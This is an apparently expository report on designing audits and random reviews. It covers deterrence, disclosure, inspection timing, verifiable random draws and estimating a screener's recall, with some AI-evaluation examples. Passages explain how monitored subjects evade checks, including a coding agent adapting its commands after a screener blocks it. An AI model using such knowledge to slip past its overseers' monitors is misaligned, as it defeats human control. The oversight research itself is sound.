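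Without a lower penalty, extra audits can do net harm. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, audits wrongly accuse an honest applicant α times as often as they catch a faker. Suppose an applicant gains 1 from acceptance, loses 5 if caught and loses 0.2 by faking, and α is 0.22. Unqualified applicants then stop faking once the detection rate reaches 13%, when the firm wrongly accuses about 3% of honest applicants. Raising the rate to 50% would deter nobody else but would wrongly accuse 11% of honest applicants. Above 76%, honest applicants would stop applying because the risk of a false accusation would outweigh the benefit of acceptance. Accuracy is therefore highest at the rate that just deters faking, as long as the gain from deterrence there is larger than the loss from false accusations.

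A firm and a social planner (an imagined decision-maker who counts everyone's welfare) can want the same amount of deterrence but disagree on how to produce it. Each check costs the firm money and risks rejecting a good applicant, but the firm doesn't bear the suffering of someone it wrongly punishes. It therefore prefers the heaviest penalty allowed and as little detection as possible. The planner also counts that suffering, so it prefers a lighter penalty with more checks.

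In one of the paper's simulations, the gain from cheating, D, is 0.85 and the penalty, Δ, is capped at 8. With these parameters, the paper's formulas have the firm choose a Δ of 8 and a detection rate of 11%, while the planner chooses a Δ of about 4.8 and a rate of 18%. If D were half as large, the planner would keep the same Δ and halve the detection rate. The planner therefore responds to more profitable cheating with more checks, without changing the penalty.

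The planner and the firm disagree only if doubling the penalty more than doubles the harm to a wrongly accused person. This is plausible when a penalty could bankrupt someone or take away their only source of income. If the harm rose only in proportion to the penalty, every mix with equal deterrence would do the same total harm to innocent people, and the planner would choose the heaviest penalty, as the firm does.

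The firm's preference for less detection also disappears if the firm cannot change the penalty. In a simulation with fixed penalties and a high rate of false accusations, the best detection rate was about 80% for the firm and about 75% for society, because the firm ignored part of the harm that each extra audit caused. Anyone judging a scheme should therefore ask who sets the penalty as well as who pays for the reviews.

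### What the models assume about reviews and penalties

The models leave out different parts of the problem, so an overseer who uses a review rate from one of them should check whether its assumptions fit the overseer's own case.

| Model | What a review achieves | Who sets the penalty | Wrongful accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | Always exposes a false claim | Fixed in advance, and at least as large as the payment | None |
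| Ebrahimi and Franceschetti | Detects a fake with a probability that does not depend on its size | The firm, up to a cap | Included when the paper compares penalties with detection |
| Blocki and colleagues, both papers | Always exposes a violation, and outsiders find the rest | The organisation, which bears a cost for severity | None |
| Kim and colleagues | Lowers the attacker's payoff at a protected target | No separate penalty | None |

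Reviewer accuracy is the easiest omission to correct. If reviewers recognise 90% of false claims, the agency in the two-category example must audit just over 27.8% of high claims instead of 25%. At the 13.6% accuracy of Anthropic's paid testers, claimants would gain by lying even if the agency audited every claim, because a false claim would still be worth 1.46 on average.

The assumption that a fake's size doesn't affect its chance of detection is harder to replace. If larger fakes are easier to detect, subjects may prefer several small fakes to one large one, and the firm can no longer treat each feature separately. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti simulated this case and found that auditing remained worthwhile unless even large fakes usually escaped detection.

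In all of these models, subjects also know the review rates, unlike the potential takers in the Red Cross experiment, and believe them.

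## Deciding what to announce and proving the draw was random

A review rate deters only subjects who know about it and believe it. An overseer can separately publish or withhold the review rates, the screener's criteria, the score of a particular case, and the result of the draw that sends unflagged cases to reviewers. Secrecy is most useful for the result of the draw and least useful for the rates.

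### Publishing the review rates

An overseer loses nothing by publishing its review rate if the rate is high enough to deter violations, but publishing a rate that is too low shows subjects that violations are worth the risk. An organisation that reviews 0.51% of unflagged cases might prefer to let people assume the figure is higher, but this works only until subjects compare experiences.

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) asked when an authority should announce exactly what it will check. Using police and speeding drivers as a metaphor, he concluded that announcing the location of checks makes sense when detection is expensive. For the same reason, schools should tell students who find learning hard exactly what a test will cover, and be vaguer with abler students.

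Whether to announce which categories will be reviewed depends on how much risk it takes to deter subjects. Suppose unflagged cases fall into ten equal categories and the staff can review every case in one of them. If they pick the category at random and keep it secret, every subject faces a 10% risk of review. This deters everyone if a 5% risk is enough, but nobody if it takes 20%. If it takes 20%, the overseer can deter the subjects in one category by announcing that category. It can deter the subjects in five categories by announcing all five and reviewing a random 20% of the cases in each. Both announcements backfire if subjects can easily move to a category that is not on the list.

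Hiding the rates can also encourage bigger lies. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) describes an experiment with 170 students at Paderborn University in Germany. Each student privately drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 and reported the number. One student per session won €15 times the reported number, unless punished for lying. The chance of a check rose from 10% for a reported one to 60% for a six, in steps of 10 percentage points. Bigger lies, if exposed, were more likely to be punished, and a punished winner got €7.50 times the true number. Unknown to the students, 95 of the 100 cards were twos, so the researchers could identify the liars.

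Either a human or an algorithm did the checking. Half of the groups knew the rules above, and the others knew only that the human or algorithm would decide whether to check and whether to reduce the prize. The actual probabilities were the same for everyone.

| Verifier and rules | Students | Overstated their number | Claimed a six | Average overstatement among liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, disclosed | 48 | 48% | 13% | 2.3 |
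| Algorithm, disclosed | 41 | 49% | 10% | 2.4 |
| Human, undisclosed | 43 | 40% | 21% | 3.1 |
| Algorithm, undisclosed | 38 | 58% | 47% | 3.7 |

The share of students who lied did not differ significantly between the groups, but the size of the lies did. Students told bigger lies to the algorithm than to the human when the rules were secret (p = 0.044), but who did the checking made no significant difference when the rules were public. The clearest result is that lies to the algorithm grew from 2.4 to 3.7 when its rules were secret (p < 0.0001), close to the maximum of 4 for a student who drew a two.

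Protte and Mir Djawadi suggest that people find it easier to justify lying to a machine whose rules they do not know. Students who were shown the rules also learned that bigger claims were checked more often, which may explain much of the difference.

The comparison of sizes covers only the liars, about 20 per group, although the algorithm results remain significant when it includes honest students. Lying was also profitable in this experiment, since a winner who had drawn a two could expect €60 from claiming a six and only €30 from telling the truth. The experiment therefore cannot show how disclosure works when penalties are high enough to deter lying. Its results support publishing the review rates and how they rise with the size of a claim. Because the hidden rules were only probabilities, the experiment does not test whether to publish what a screener looks for.

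### Criteria and scores

Publishing the screener's criteria is riskier, because it can show subjects which violations draw no flag. This matters less where the criteria measure something the violation requires. Publication can also help honest subjects avoid false flags and contest the ones they get. A reasonable compromise is to publish the rules the overseer enforces and the evidence that would clear a subject, but not the screener's features or threshold. The overseer should still set its penalties and random review rate as though the criteria had leaked, because subjects may work them out from experience.

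Whether to disclose a particular case's score is a different question, because the case already exists when it is scored. *Costless Information and Costly Verification* (Kattwinkel and Knoepfle, 2019) models an authority that must answer yes or no to someone who wants a yes whatever the facts are. The authority has a free but imperfect signal about the facts, much like a screener's score, and can pay to learn the truth. Its best rule is to say yes without checking if the signal is above a cut-off, and otherwise to say no unless the person appeals. It checks every appeal. The authority does equally well with this rule if the person knows the signal, so it gains nothing by keeping the signal secret.

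The paper gives the example of a court where half of the defendants are guilty and a pretrial investigation points to the right answer two-thirds of the time. The court wants to acquit every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones, while giving guilty defendants no reason to plead innocent. If defendants know what the investigation found, the court has to try half of those who plead innocent, or 25% of all defendants. If they don't know, the court can limit trials to defendants who plead innocent when the investigation points to guilt, and try three-quarters of them. A guilty defendant then has a 50% chance of acquittal with either plea, and only 12.5% of all defendants go to trial.

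The court can halve the number of trials even if it discloses what the investigation found. It acquits guilty defendants a quarter of the time when the investigation points to guilt and always when it points to innocence, so it still acquits half of them overall. A guilty defendant who knows the finding then has nothing to gain from lying, and the court again tries only 12.5% of defendants. Kattwinkel and Knoepfle note that legal practice has moved towards openness. Austria's code of 1803 required courts to tell defendants little more than that they were accused, whereas the modern code entitles defendants to know all potential charges.

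The result depends on several conditions:

- The authority commits to its rule before it sees the signal.
- It cannot use payments that depend on what the person reports.
- A check always reveals the truth.
- The person cannot change the facts or the signal.

If large payments are possible, keeping the signal secret becomes valuable, because the authority can make people bet on what it is. Secrecy can also help when a higher signal makes approval less attractive to the authority for its own reasons. For example, an employer's signal might be the quality of a rival candidate, in a setting where strong candidates tend to apply at the same time.

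A licence application fits these conditions fairly well if refusal is the only penalty and the applicant cannot revise the file. A coding agent that can try another command after a block does not fit them, because it can adapt to what the screener blocked. An overseer can therefore safely release a score once the case is final, if the subject will not submit many more like it. A firm with thousands of similar claims can learn about the criteria from each score.

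### Random or regular timing

When an overseer inspects the same subject repeatedly, keeping the dates secret is not enough if they follow a pattern. Inspectors usually arrive at US nursing homes without notice but on a fairly predictable schedule. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, by Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, found that homes reduced their effort after an inspection and increased it as the next one approached, and that patient survival rose and fell with that effort. Frequent visits can make this worse. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018), an earlier paper on the Chilean fish vendors, reports that hiding was about 3.5 times as common under frequent, predictable visits as under any other schedule.

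A regulator that mainly wants information should inspect at fixed intervals, according to *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020). The paper models a firm that profits from a reputation for quality and a regulator that pays for each inspection. Random inspections are the cheapest way to make the firm keep up its effort, because an inspection could come at any time. But they sometimes come soon after the previous one, when the regulator has little to learn.

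When both aims matter, the best policy in the model divides firms into two groups. A firm that has just had an inspection gets a "holiday" of fixed length. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some of these firms immediately and moves the rest to a pool, where every firm faces the same constant risk of inspection. The model leaves out fines, so the holiday would be dangerous for an overseer whose subjects can gain a lot from one quick violation.

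When to inspect also depends on whether violations shorten or prolong the activity under inspection. Suppose a subject decides once whether to neglect a machine, and the overseer can either inspect after two years or toss a coin to choose between one year and three. If a neglected machine has a 50% chance of surviving each year, it is still running at a two-year inspection 25% of the time. The coin toss raises the average to 31%, so a negligent subject is a quarter more likely to face an inspection, which strengthens the deterrent by the same proportion. If a well-kept machine has a 90% chance of surviving each year, the coin toss barely changes the chance that the overseer has to pay for an inspection (81.5% instead of 81.0%).

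The opposite is true when violations prolong the activity. If a start-up's founder diverts investors' money, the product takes longer and the funding continues. Randomising then raises the cost of inspecting an honest founder and adds little deterrence, so fixed dates are cheaper. With the coin toss, a subject who is not inspected after one year also knows that no inspection will come for two more years. A constant risk of inspection removes that safe period.

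*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers similar options for outside evaluators of AI developers: ad hoc, periodic and event-based reviews, and unannounced random spot checks. It suggests that periodic reviews could provide a baseline while event-based reviews respond to changes in risk. But developers would have to report the events that trigger a review, and they might disagree with the evaluators about which events count. Event-based reviews are therefore a poor substitute for spot checks, whose timing developers do not influence.

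### When subjects can count the inspections

In 1962 the mathematician Melvin Dresher analysed how to spread a few inspections over a larger number of periods. The subject sees each inspection and can violate at most once. If a violation goes undetected, the subject gains 1 and the inspector loses 1. Detection reverses these payoffs, and compliance gives both players zero. The table shows the inspector's payoff in the smallest interesting case, which has two periods and one inspection.

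| | Subject complies in period 1 | Subject violates in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect in period 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Save the inspection | 0 | −1 |

The top left entry is −1 because an inspector who uses the only inspection on a compliant subject has none left for period 2, and the subject then violates without being caught. The entry below it is 0 because the subject knows an inspection is certain in period 2 and so complies.

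Let p be the probability of inspecting in period 1. A subject who complies in period 1 gains p on average, and one who violates gains (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. The inspector makes these equal by setting p to 1/3, so the inspection falls in period 2 two-thirds of the time. The subject gains 1/3 on average either way.

We can solve a longer game using shorter ones. Each period leaves one fewer period to play and, if the inspector visited, one fewer inspection. The values of these shorter games go into the same kind of table, which gives the value of the longer game.

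| Periods | Inspections | Chance of inspecting in period 1 | Subject's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 33% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 43% | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1 | 9% | 0.82 |
| 10 | 5 | 40% | 0.20 |

Von Stengel extends the game to subjects who plan several violations with different gains, such as thefts of nuclear material, the last of which completes a bomb. Detection ends the game, and the penalty is a fixed multiple of what the detected violation would have gained. Under these rules, the inspector's best probabilities do not depend on how many violations the subject plans. With three periods and one inspection, the inspector visits in period 1 with probability 25% whether the subject plans one violation or two. A second violation of equal value still raises the subject's average gain from 0.50 to 0.75. Von Stengel also proves that the inspector's probabilities stay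 the same only if the penalty is proportional to the gain.

Even a binding commitment to this schedule deters the subject only while inspections remain. Once they run out, the subject violates in every period until it has committed all the violations it planned or no periods remain. An overseer with a weekly quota has the same problem if subjects can tell when reviewers have used it up. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could specify an overall frequency of inspections instead of a fixed number, and use a public randomising device.

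In the running example, this would mean giving every unflagged case an independent 0.51% chance of review. Earlier reviews would not make any later case safe, but the weekly workload would vary, usually between about 36 and 64 cases. If the organisation can wait until the end of the week, it can instead draw exactly 50 cases from the complete list.

### A draw that outsiders can check

Committing to a random schedule requires a device with what von Stengel calls a "verifiable probability", such as a roulette wheel. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) advises venues to automate random security decisions, because guards' own choices would not be truly random.

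An overseer can still rerun an automated draw until it produces the result they want. Suppose a favoured firm has 400 of the 9,850 unflagged cases. A fair draw of 50 would include about two of them on average, but it would miss all 400 about 13% of the time. Someone who reran the program would need about eight attempts on average to spare the firm, and the final list would show no sign of the reruns.

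A commit-and-reveal scheme prevents this. It uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. With a good function, nobody can feasibly recover a long random number from its fingerprint or find other data with the same one. The overseer can therefore publish the fingerprint of a secret number, called the seed, and later prove that it has not changed the number. A full procedure could work as follows:

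1. Before the week starts, the overseer publishes the review rate, the selection program and the fingerprint of a seed, and gives an outside auditor a copy of the seed.
2. At the end of the week, it closes the list of cases, with each case's flag status, and publishes the list's fingerprint.
3. It waits for a public random number that nobody could have known earlier, such as the result of a lottery that it named in advance.
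4. The program combines the seed, the public number and each unflagged case's reference to give that case a number between 0 and 1. Every case with a number below ρ goes to review.
5. The overseer keeps the selection secret until the reviews begin, and logs every selected case, its reviewer and the verdict.
6. Afterwards it reveals the seed, and the auditor reruns the program and compares the selection with the log.

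If the draw came before the list closed, an insider could remove a selected case or change its flag. The seed and the public number protect against different kinds of cheating. If the draw used only the seed, an insider who knew it could give a favoured case a reference that escaped selection. If it used only the public number, subjects who knew the program and their case references could work out the selection as soon as the lottery result appeared. Learning the selection early does little harm if the overseer already holds all the evidence, but it is dangerous if a subject can still destroy records. Because the auditor has a copy of the seed, an overseer that dislikes the selection cannot claim to have lost the seed.

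Avenhaus and Krieger, writing about unannounced inspections of nuclear plants, distinguish inspections that the operator can observe, such as site visits, from those it cannot, such as remote surveillance. An operator who sees inspectors arrive knows without a log that the inspection took place, but a subject usually cannot tell whether anyone has read an unflagged file.

The operator cannot tell from one visit whether its date was random. The inspectors cannot finalize the list and draw from it later, because the operator can move material until they arrive. A public lottery alone would reveal the date in advance. With a secret seed for each year, the inspectorate could keep the dates hidden and let the operator check them after the year ended.

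### What skipped draws cost

A fair draw achieves little if the overseer can ignore it without anyone noticing. Random reviews find so few violations that a busy manager who cancels them will rarely see any immediate harm.

Suppose the organisation reviews 20% of a stratum of large claims, and the penalty for a violation is four times the gain. A violation then gains nothing on average. If managers skip one draw in four, the average review rate falls to 15%, and a violation gains a quarter of its full value on average. Subjects who expect this will violate, so the organisation loses the deterrent while still doing three-quarters of the work. It could announce 27% to allow for the skipped draws, but that works only if subjects cannot predict which draws will be skipped. If managers always cancel draws in the busiest week of the month, subjects can save their violations for that week.

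An auditor can discourage the overseer from skipping selected cases by checking a random sample of them. If the overseer skips 10 of 50 selected cases, an auditor who requests the completed reviews for 10 of the 50, chosen at random, has a 92% chance of finding at least one missing. The auditor should count a selected case as skipped even if the overseer had a good reason to drop it. If reviewers may pass over cases that take too long, subjects can protect a violation by making the file tedious to read.

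## Estimating what the screener misses

Random reviews also let the overseer estimate the screener's recall. Reviewing only flagged cases hides recall because the unflagged cases are never labelled, which is an example of the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper, formalised this problem for machine learning, using bail decisions as an example.

### How retraining can entrench a blind spot

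*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining a model only on verdicts for the cases it selected can move it as far as possible from the right model, even if nobody changes their behavior in response to it. The paper's example concerns acceptance decisions, but it also applies to a screener. Suppose every case is a violation, 90% of a common type and 10% of a rare type. The screener has one setting, θ, which cannot be negative. It gives rare cases a score of θ and common cases a score of −θ, and flags any case that scores zero or more.

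If θ starts above zero, the screener flags only the rare type. Reviewers confirm every flag, so retraining raises θ to its maximum, which also maximizes the screener's confidence that the common type is harmless. If reviewers had judged every case, retraining would have set θ to zero, and the screener would have flagged everything.

Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated 400 rounds of retraining by a lender that saw repayments only from the applicants it accepted. Adding data from earlier rounds hardly helped. A standard statistical correction made the model diverge, possibly because the correction's assumptions fail when a fixed threshold decides who is accepted. Their method did much better by assuming the worst about rejected applicants, within limits that depend on how much repayment rates differ between similar applicants. The lender cannot learn this from accepted applicants alone.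 In one version, it estimated the difference from a small group it had accepted at random.

Insurers face the same problem when they investigate only the most suspicious claims. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) simulates an insurer learning how much each of two characteristics contributes to fraud. When the insurer always investigated the claim with the highest predicted risk, it kept choosing claims with the maximum value of both characteristics. It could therefore learn their combined effect but not their separate effects, and its estimates settled on wrong values. When it chose claims at random, with probabilities proportional to their predicted risk, its estimates settled on the true values. The simulation ran each strategy 50 times, with 1,000 investigations per run. The paper does not prove that the randomised strategy always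 works.

Field evidence suggests that a screener's blind spots last. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examines nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public library of rules that flag suspicious activity in computer logs. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers can add an exclusion, which stops the rule from raising alerts in a given circumstance. They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force three years later. Exclusions lasted about as long on rules that were the library's only means of detecting a type of attack as on other rules. The paper suggests that people review a rule when it raises an alert, so an exclusion removes the alerts that would lead someone to reconsider the exclusion.

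### Weighting the random reviews

The overseer combines the verdicts from random review with those on flagged cases using inverse-probability weighting, which weights each reviewed case by 1 divided by its chance of review.

Let π_i be the probability that case i goes to a reviewer. Let R_i be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, and let Y_i be 1 if the case is a violation and 0 if it is lawful. The estimated number of violations is

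T̂ = Σ R_i Y_i/π_i.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true total on average over all possible draws. The proof takes two lines:

E[R_i Y_i/π_i] = Y_i × E[R_i]/π_i = Y_i × π_i/π_i = Y_i,

so E[T̂] = Σ Y_i, which is the true number of violations.

In the running example, π_i is 1 for flagged cases and 1/197 for unflagged ones. The estimate is therefore the 40 confirmed flags plus 197 for every violation that random review finds. In about 95% of weeks it finds none, and the estimate is 40. In almost all other weeks it finds one, and the estimate is 237. Over many weeks the estimates average 50, which is correct, but no single week's estimate is close to that.

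The standard deviation of the weekly estimate is about 44, more than four times the number of missed violations. Averaging the estimates over a year reduces it to about 6. If nothing important changed during the year, the overseer could then estimate that the screener misses roughly ten violations a week, give or take six.

Each reviewer error on a random case also counts 197 times. If reviewers recognise only 90% of violations, the estimated total averages 45 instead of 50. Mistaking lawful cases for violations distorts the estimate much more. If reviewers do this with 2% of lawful cases, 50 random reviews produce about one false violation a week, and the overseer would estimate that the screener misses more than 200 violations a week when it actually misses ten. A second, independent reading of each violation found by random review would correct most of this error and take little time,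 because random review finds so few.

The method requires every case to have a known, positive chance of review. If the overseer exempts 1,000 long-standing customers from random review, the estimate covers only the other 8,850 unflagged cases, and the exempt group could contain anywhere from zero to 1,000 violations. Statistical adjustment cannot replace the missing verdicts. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail when only selected cases receive labels, even if the data include everything that influenced the selection.

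*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies what analysts can conclude when a decision-maker may have used information missing from the data. In general, they can find only a range of possible values. To get a single figure, they must assume that selection is unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded features, and that every kind of case has a real chance of selection. A properly run random sample meets both conditions by design.

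### What a clean sample rules out

A week in which random review finds nothing gives an estimate of zero missed violations, which is misleading without an upper bound. If a share p of unflagged cases are violations, n random reviews find none of them with probability of about (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. With 50 clean reviews, the bound is 5.8%, or about 570 of the 9,850 unflagged cases. The table extends the calculation to longer clean periods, assuming the miss rate stays the same.

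| Clean weeks | Random reviews | Upper bound on misses per week | Recall at that bound | Chance of a period this clean if ten are missed each week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 570 | 7% | 95% |
| 4 | 200 | 146 | 21% | 82% |
| 12 | 600 | 49 | 45% | 54% |
| 52 | 2,600 | 11 | 78% | 7% |

After 12 weeks of finding no missed violations, the overseer still cannot rule out that the screener misses more than half of all violations. Finding one in those 12 weeks would raise the upper bound on missed violations from 49 to about 78 a week.

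Finding no misses in a small sample matters most when the sample represents a large group. To measure how well their program identified new exclusions, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran hand-checked a sample of the revisions it had not marked. In a group of 354 revisions, three of the nine they could judge were misses, which implies 118 in the whole group. In a group of 73, one of five was a miss, which implies about 15. They found no misses in their samples from the two remaining groups and estimated the program's recall at 91%.

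The zero misses in one of those two groups came from a sample of only 13 of its 5,861 revisions. By the formula above, up to 21% of that group, or about 1,200 revisions, could be misses, and recall could then be as low as 50%. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran gave a separate interval for each group because a single interval for recall would have implied too much precision.

### Dividing random reviews among strata

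The overseer can get a more precise estimate from the same 50 reviews by drawing a separate random sample from each stratum. Neyman allocation minimises the variance of the estimate by setting the number of reviews in stratum s in proportion to N_s × S_s, where N_s is the number of cases in the stratum and S_s is the standard deviation of their verdicts. If a share p of the cases are violations, S_s is √(p(1 − p)), which is close to √p when violations are rare. A stratum with 100 times the violation rate of another therefore has about ten times the share of its cases reviewed.

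Suppose 850 of the unflagged cases score just below the screener's threshold and contain eight of the ten missed violations, while the other 9,000 contain two. Dividing 50 reviews between these two strata in proportion to size puts about four in the smaller one. Neyman allocation puts 19 there, which cuts the standard deviation of the estimate from 44 to 30. Getting the same precision without strata would take about twice as many reviews.

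But the most informative allocation can weaken deterrence. In this example, the review rate for the 9,000 low-scoring cases falls from 0.51% to 0.34%, and the smallest penalty that deters a subject with a low score rises from 196 to 289 times the gain. An overseer mainly worried about subjects who know how to get a low score should review more of these cases than under Neyman's rule.

The overseer also needs estimates of the violation rates, usually from a pilot sample. If the pilot finds no violations in a stratum, the formula assigns it no further reviews, although its true rate is unknown. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026), a study of job adverts labelled by AI, avoids this by using the rule-of-three bound in place of zero. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) sets a minimum review probability for every case.

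Tests on AI systems suggest that avoiding a bad allocation matters more than finding the best one. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, on a set of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the answers into strata by the model's stated confidence in each one. Stated confidence was often too high across the models they studied, but this does not bias the estimate, because confidence only determines the strata and the draw within each stratum is random.

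GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly. For each kind of audit, the table shows the typical error in estimating that figure from 200 checked answers, based on 5,000 simulated audits.

| Allocation of the 200 checks | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The same number in each stratum | 4.56 |
| In proportion to stratum size | 2.46 |
| Neyman, using the true accuracy of each stratum | 2.41 |

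Reviewing equal numbers from each stratum performed badly because a few strata held most of the answers. Neyman allocation was barely better than proportional allocation. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, reviewing every stratum at the same rate gave a variance only 8% above the best possible. Neyman's rule probably helps more when violations are rare, because the standard deviation then differs more between strata. A stratum's standard deviation is 0.5 when half its cases are violations and 0.4 when a fifth are, but in the example above those of the two strata differ by a factor of more than six.

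### Adding a model's predictions

Augmented inverse-probability weighting also uses a model's prediction for every case, including those that nobody reviews. If m_i is the predicted probability that case i is a violation, the estimate is

T̂ = Σ [m_i + R_i(Y_i − m_i)/π_i].

The first term adds up the predictions, and the second uses the reviewed cases to correct them. Averaged over all possible draws, a violation contributes m_i + (1 − m_i) = 1 and a lawful case contributes m_i − m_i = 0. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the model is poor, as long as the prediction for a case does not use that case's own verdict. In practice, analysts divide the cases into groups and predict each group with a model trained on the others.

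A good model reduces the variance, because the weights then multiply only the model's errors. Ameur and colleagues tested this on AI agents graded by a second AI, called a judge. The judge's accuracy can depend on what an agent does, which is a problem for the common shortcut of measuring the judge's error rates once, on a hand-checked sample, and using them to correct every agent's scores. In an earlier analysis they cite, three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes when the agent's record was short, but only 18% to 48% when it was long.

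In a simulated comparison of four agents, the shortcut misjudged one agent's success rate by 24.5 percentage points on average and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts. Augmented weighting with random human audits kept the average error below 0.3 points for every agent, and its 95% intervals contained the true rate about 94% to 95% of the time. In a separate simulation, auditing 12% of an agent's tasks gave a typical error of about 2 points, while correcting the judge separately for each of 48 kinds of task still gave an error of 7.7 points after 4,800 hand-checked examples. These results come mostly from artificial data and treat the human verdicts as correct.

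These results show that a screener's recall on one group of subjects may not hold for another. Augmentation will probably help less in screening, because a model can rarely identify the individual violations that the screener missed. In the running example, giving every unflagged case the correct average probability of 0.1% leaves the standard deviation at about 44. Suppose a better model gave a 50% probability to each of the ten missed violations and to ten lawful cases, and zero to the rest. The standard deviation would fall to 31, but an overseer with such a model should simply send those 20 cases to reviewers.

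An AI judge may not save human work either. Choi and colleagues had eight models check each other's answers and calculated how many human labels were needed to correct for the judge's errors. Only six of the 56 pairings needed fewer labels than a plain random audit of the answers, and none did on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have required about four times as many human labels as the random audit. Judges usually erred by accepting too many wrong answers. The calculation also excludes the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to test a judge on.

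### Which violations the screener misses

Two screeners with the same recall can do different amounts of damage, depending on which violations they miss. Farahat used an AI model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job adverts as remote or not, and estimated how much more remote jobs pay. When the model labelled a job as remote, the text of the advert supported the label about 95% of the time. But the model missed 55% of the jobs that employers had marked as remote. Remote jobs appeared to pay about 9% more than comparable jobs based on the model's labels, and about 15% more after correction.

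To find the cause, Farahat removed each type of error in turn, treating the employers' own markings as the truth. Those markings gave a pay difference of 16%. Removing the model's false positives left the estimate at 8%, but removing its misses raised it to 17%. The model tended to miss long adverts that mentioned remote work only once, and these were usually for better-paid jobs. If the same number of misses had been chosen at random, the estimate would have been about 14%, so roughly two-thirds of the error came from which jobs the model missed.

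This result comes from one model and one dataset. When errors are random and the category is rare, false positives can cause more of the bias than misses do. Farahat therefore recommends a pilot that samples both flagged and unflagged records. From the first 350 adverts he audited, he could already attribute 91% of the bias to misses, with a 90% interval from 58% to 99%.

An overseer faces the equivalent danger when a screener catches small violations and misses large ones. Suppose the 40 flagged violations in the running example cost $25,000 each and the ten missed ones cost $100,000 each. Recall is then 80% by number of violations but 50% by dollar loss. The overseer can estimate the total loss with the same weighting formula by letting Y_i be the loss from case i.

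### When behaviour changes between samples

All these estimates describe the period in which the overseer drew the sample. If subjects then find a route that avoids flags, the estimate of recall no longer applies, however precise it was. Screeners for rare events are especially hard to keep up to date. Anderson, Stewart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation* that it can be impossible to assemble a representative test set when the events are rare. They add that changing data require repeated evaluation after a system goes into use.

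Pooling weeks can hide a recent change. Suppose the screener misses nothing for 11 weeks and then misses 300 violations in the twelfth. That week's 50 random reviews would find none of them about 21% of the time. In that case, the overseer would have found no misses in 12 weeks and would calculate an upper bound of 49 misses a week. That bound holds for the 12-week average of 25 but is far too low for the latest week. The 50 reviews from that week alone support an upper bound of only about 570.

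Anderson and colleagues suggest monitoring the distribution of a model's predicted probabilities, because a shift may show, before any new verdicts arrive, that the data have changed. An overseer could check the screener's scores this way every week with little effort. The check would miss subjects whose violations score the same as ordinary lawful cases, so it cannot replace random review.

An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one time chosen in advance. Even if behaviour is stable, that chance is much higher when the overseer recalculates the interval after every review and stops once the answer looks decisive. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams of up to 3,000 tasks and recalculated the interval after each task. The ordinary intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the streams.

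The simulation compared ordinary intervals with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remains valid whenever the overseer stops. For each possible value of the rate, a hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets against that value at fair odds. If the value is correct, the gambler's money has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, a result known as Ville's inequality. The overseer therefore rules out any value against which the gambler has reached $20. In the simulation, these intervals contained the true value at every check in 99.5% of the streams, but were wider on average than the ordinary ones.

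The upper bound for clean samples already has this protection if the overseer fixes the starting date in advance. The bound is wrong at some point only if the early reviews all missed violations that were common enough to find, which happens at most 5% of the time. The overseer loses this protection by restarting the count whenever a review finds a violation. If the screener misses 50 violations every week, this overseer has about a 40% chance of seeing 12 clean weeks in a row at some point in a year, and would then report that the screener misses at most 49 a week.

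A confidence sequence assumes that the true rate stays the same, so it does not protect against adaptation. Ameur and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to an unchanging agent and independently drawn tasks. An overseer should start a new count when it changes the screener or has evidence that subjects have changed their behaviour. It should also report the latest week's bound beside the pooled one.

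## Giving the screener a reason to flag

A screener's recall depends on how its developer rewards it in training and on what the developer and operator gain or lose from each flag. Suppose the developer in the running example awards one point for each flag a reviewer confirms and deducts one for each flag a reviewer rejects. With 40 correct flags and 110 false ones a week, the screener would score −70, while one that never flagged anything would score zero.

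The maker and the operator have similar reasons to prefer fewer flags. The customer sees 110 false flags every week, but random review exposes a missed violation only about once in 20 weeks, so a maker can please the customer by raising the threshold for flagging. An operator that pays for reviews saves money on every flag the screener does not raise. The statistics are unlikely to reveal this because, as in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, few caught violations can mean either good behaviour or weak monitoring.

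### A solver and an auditor

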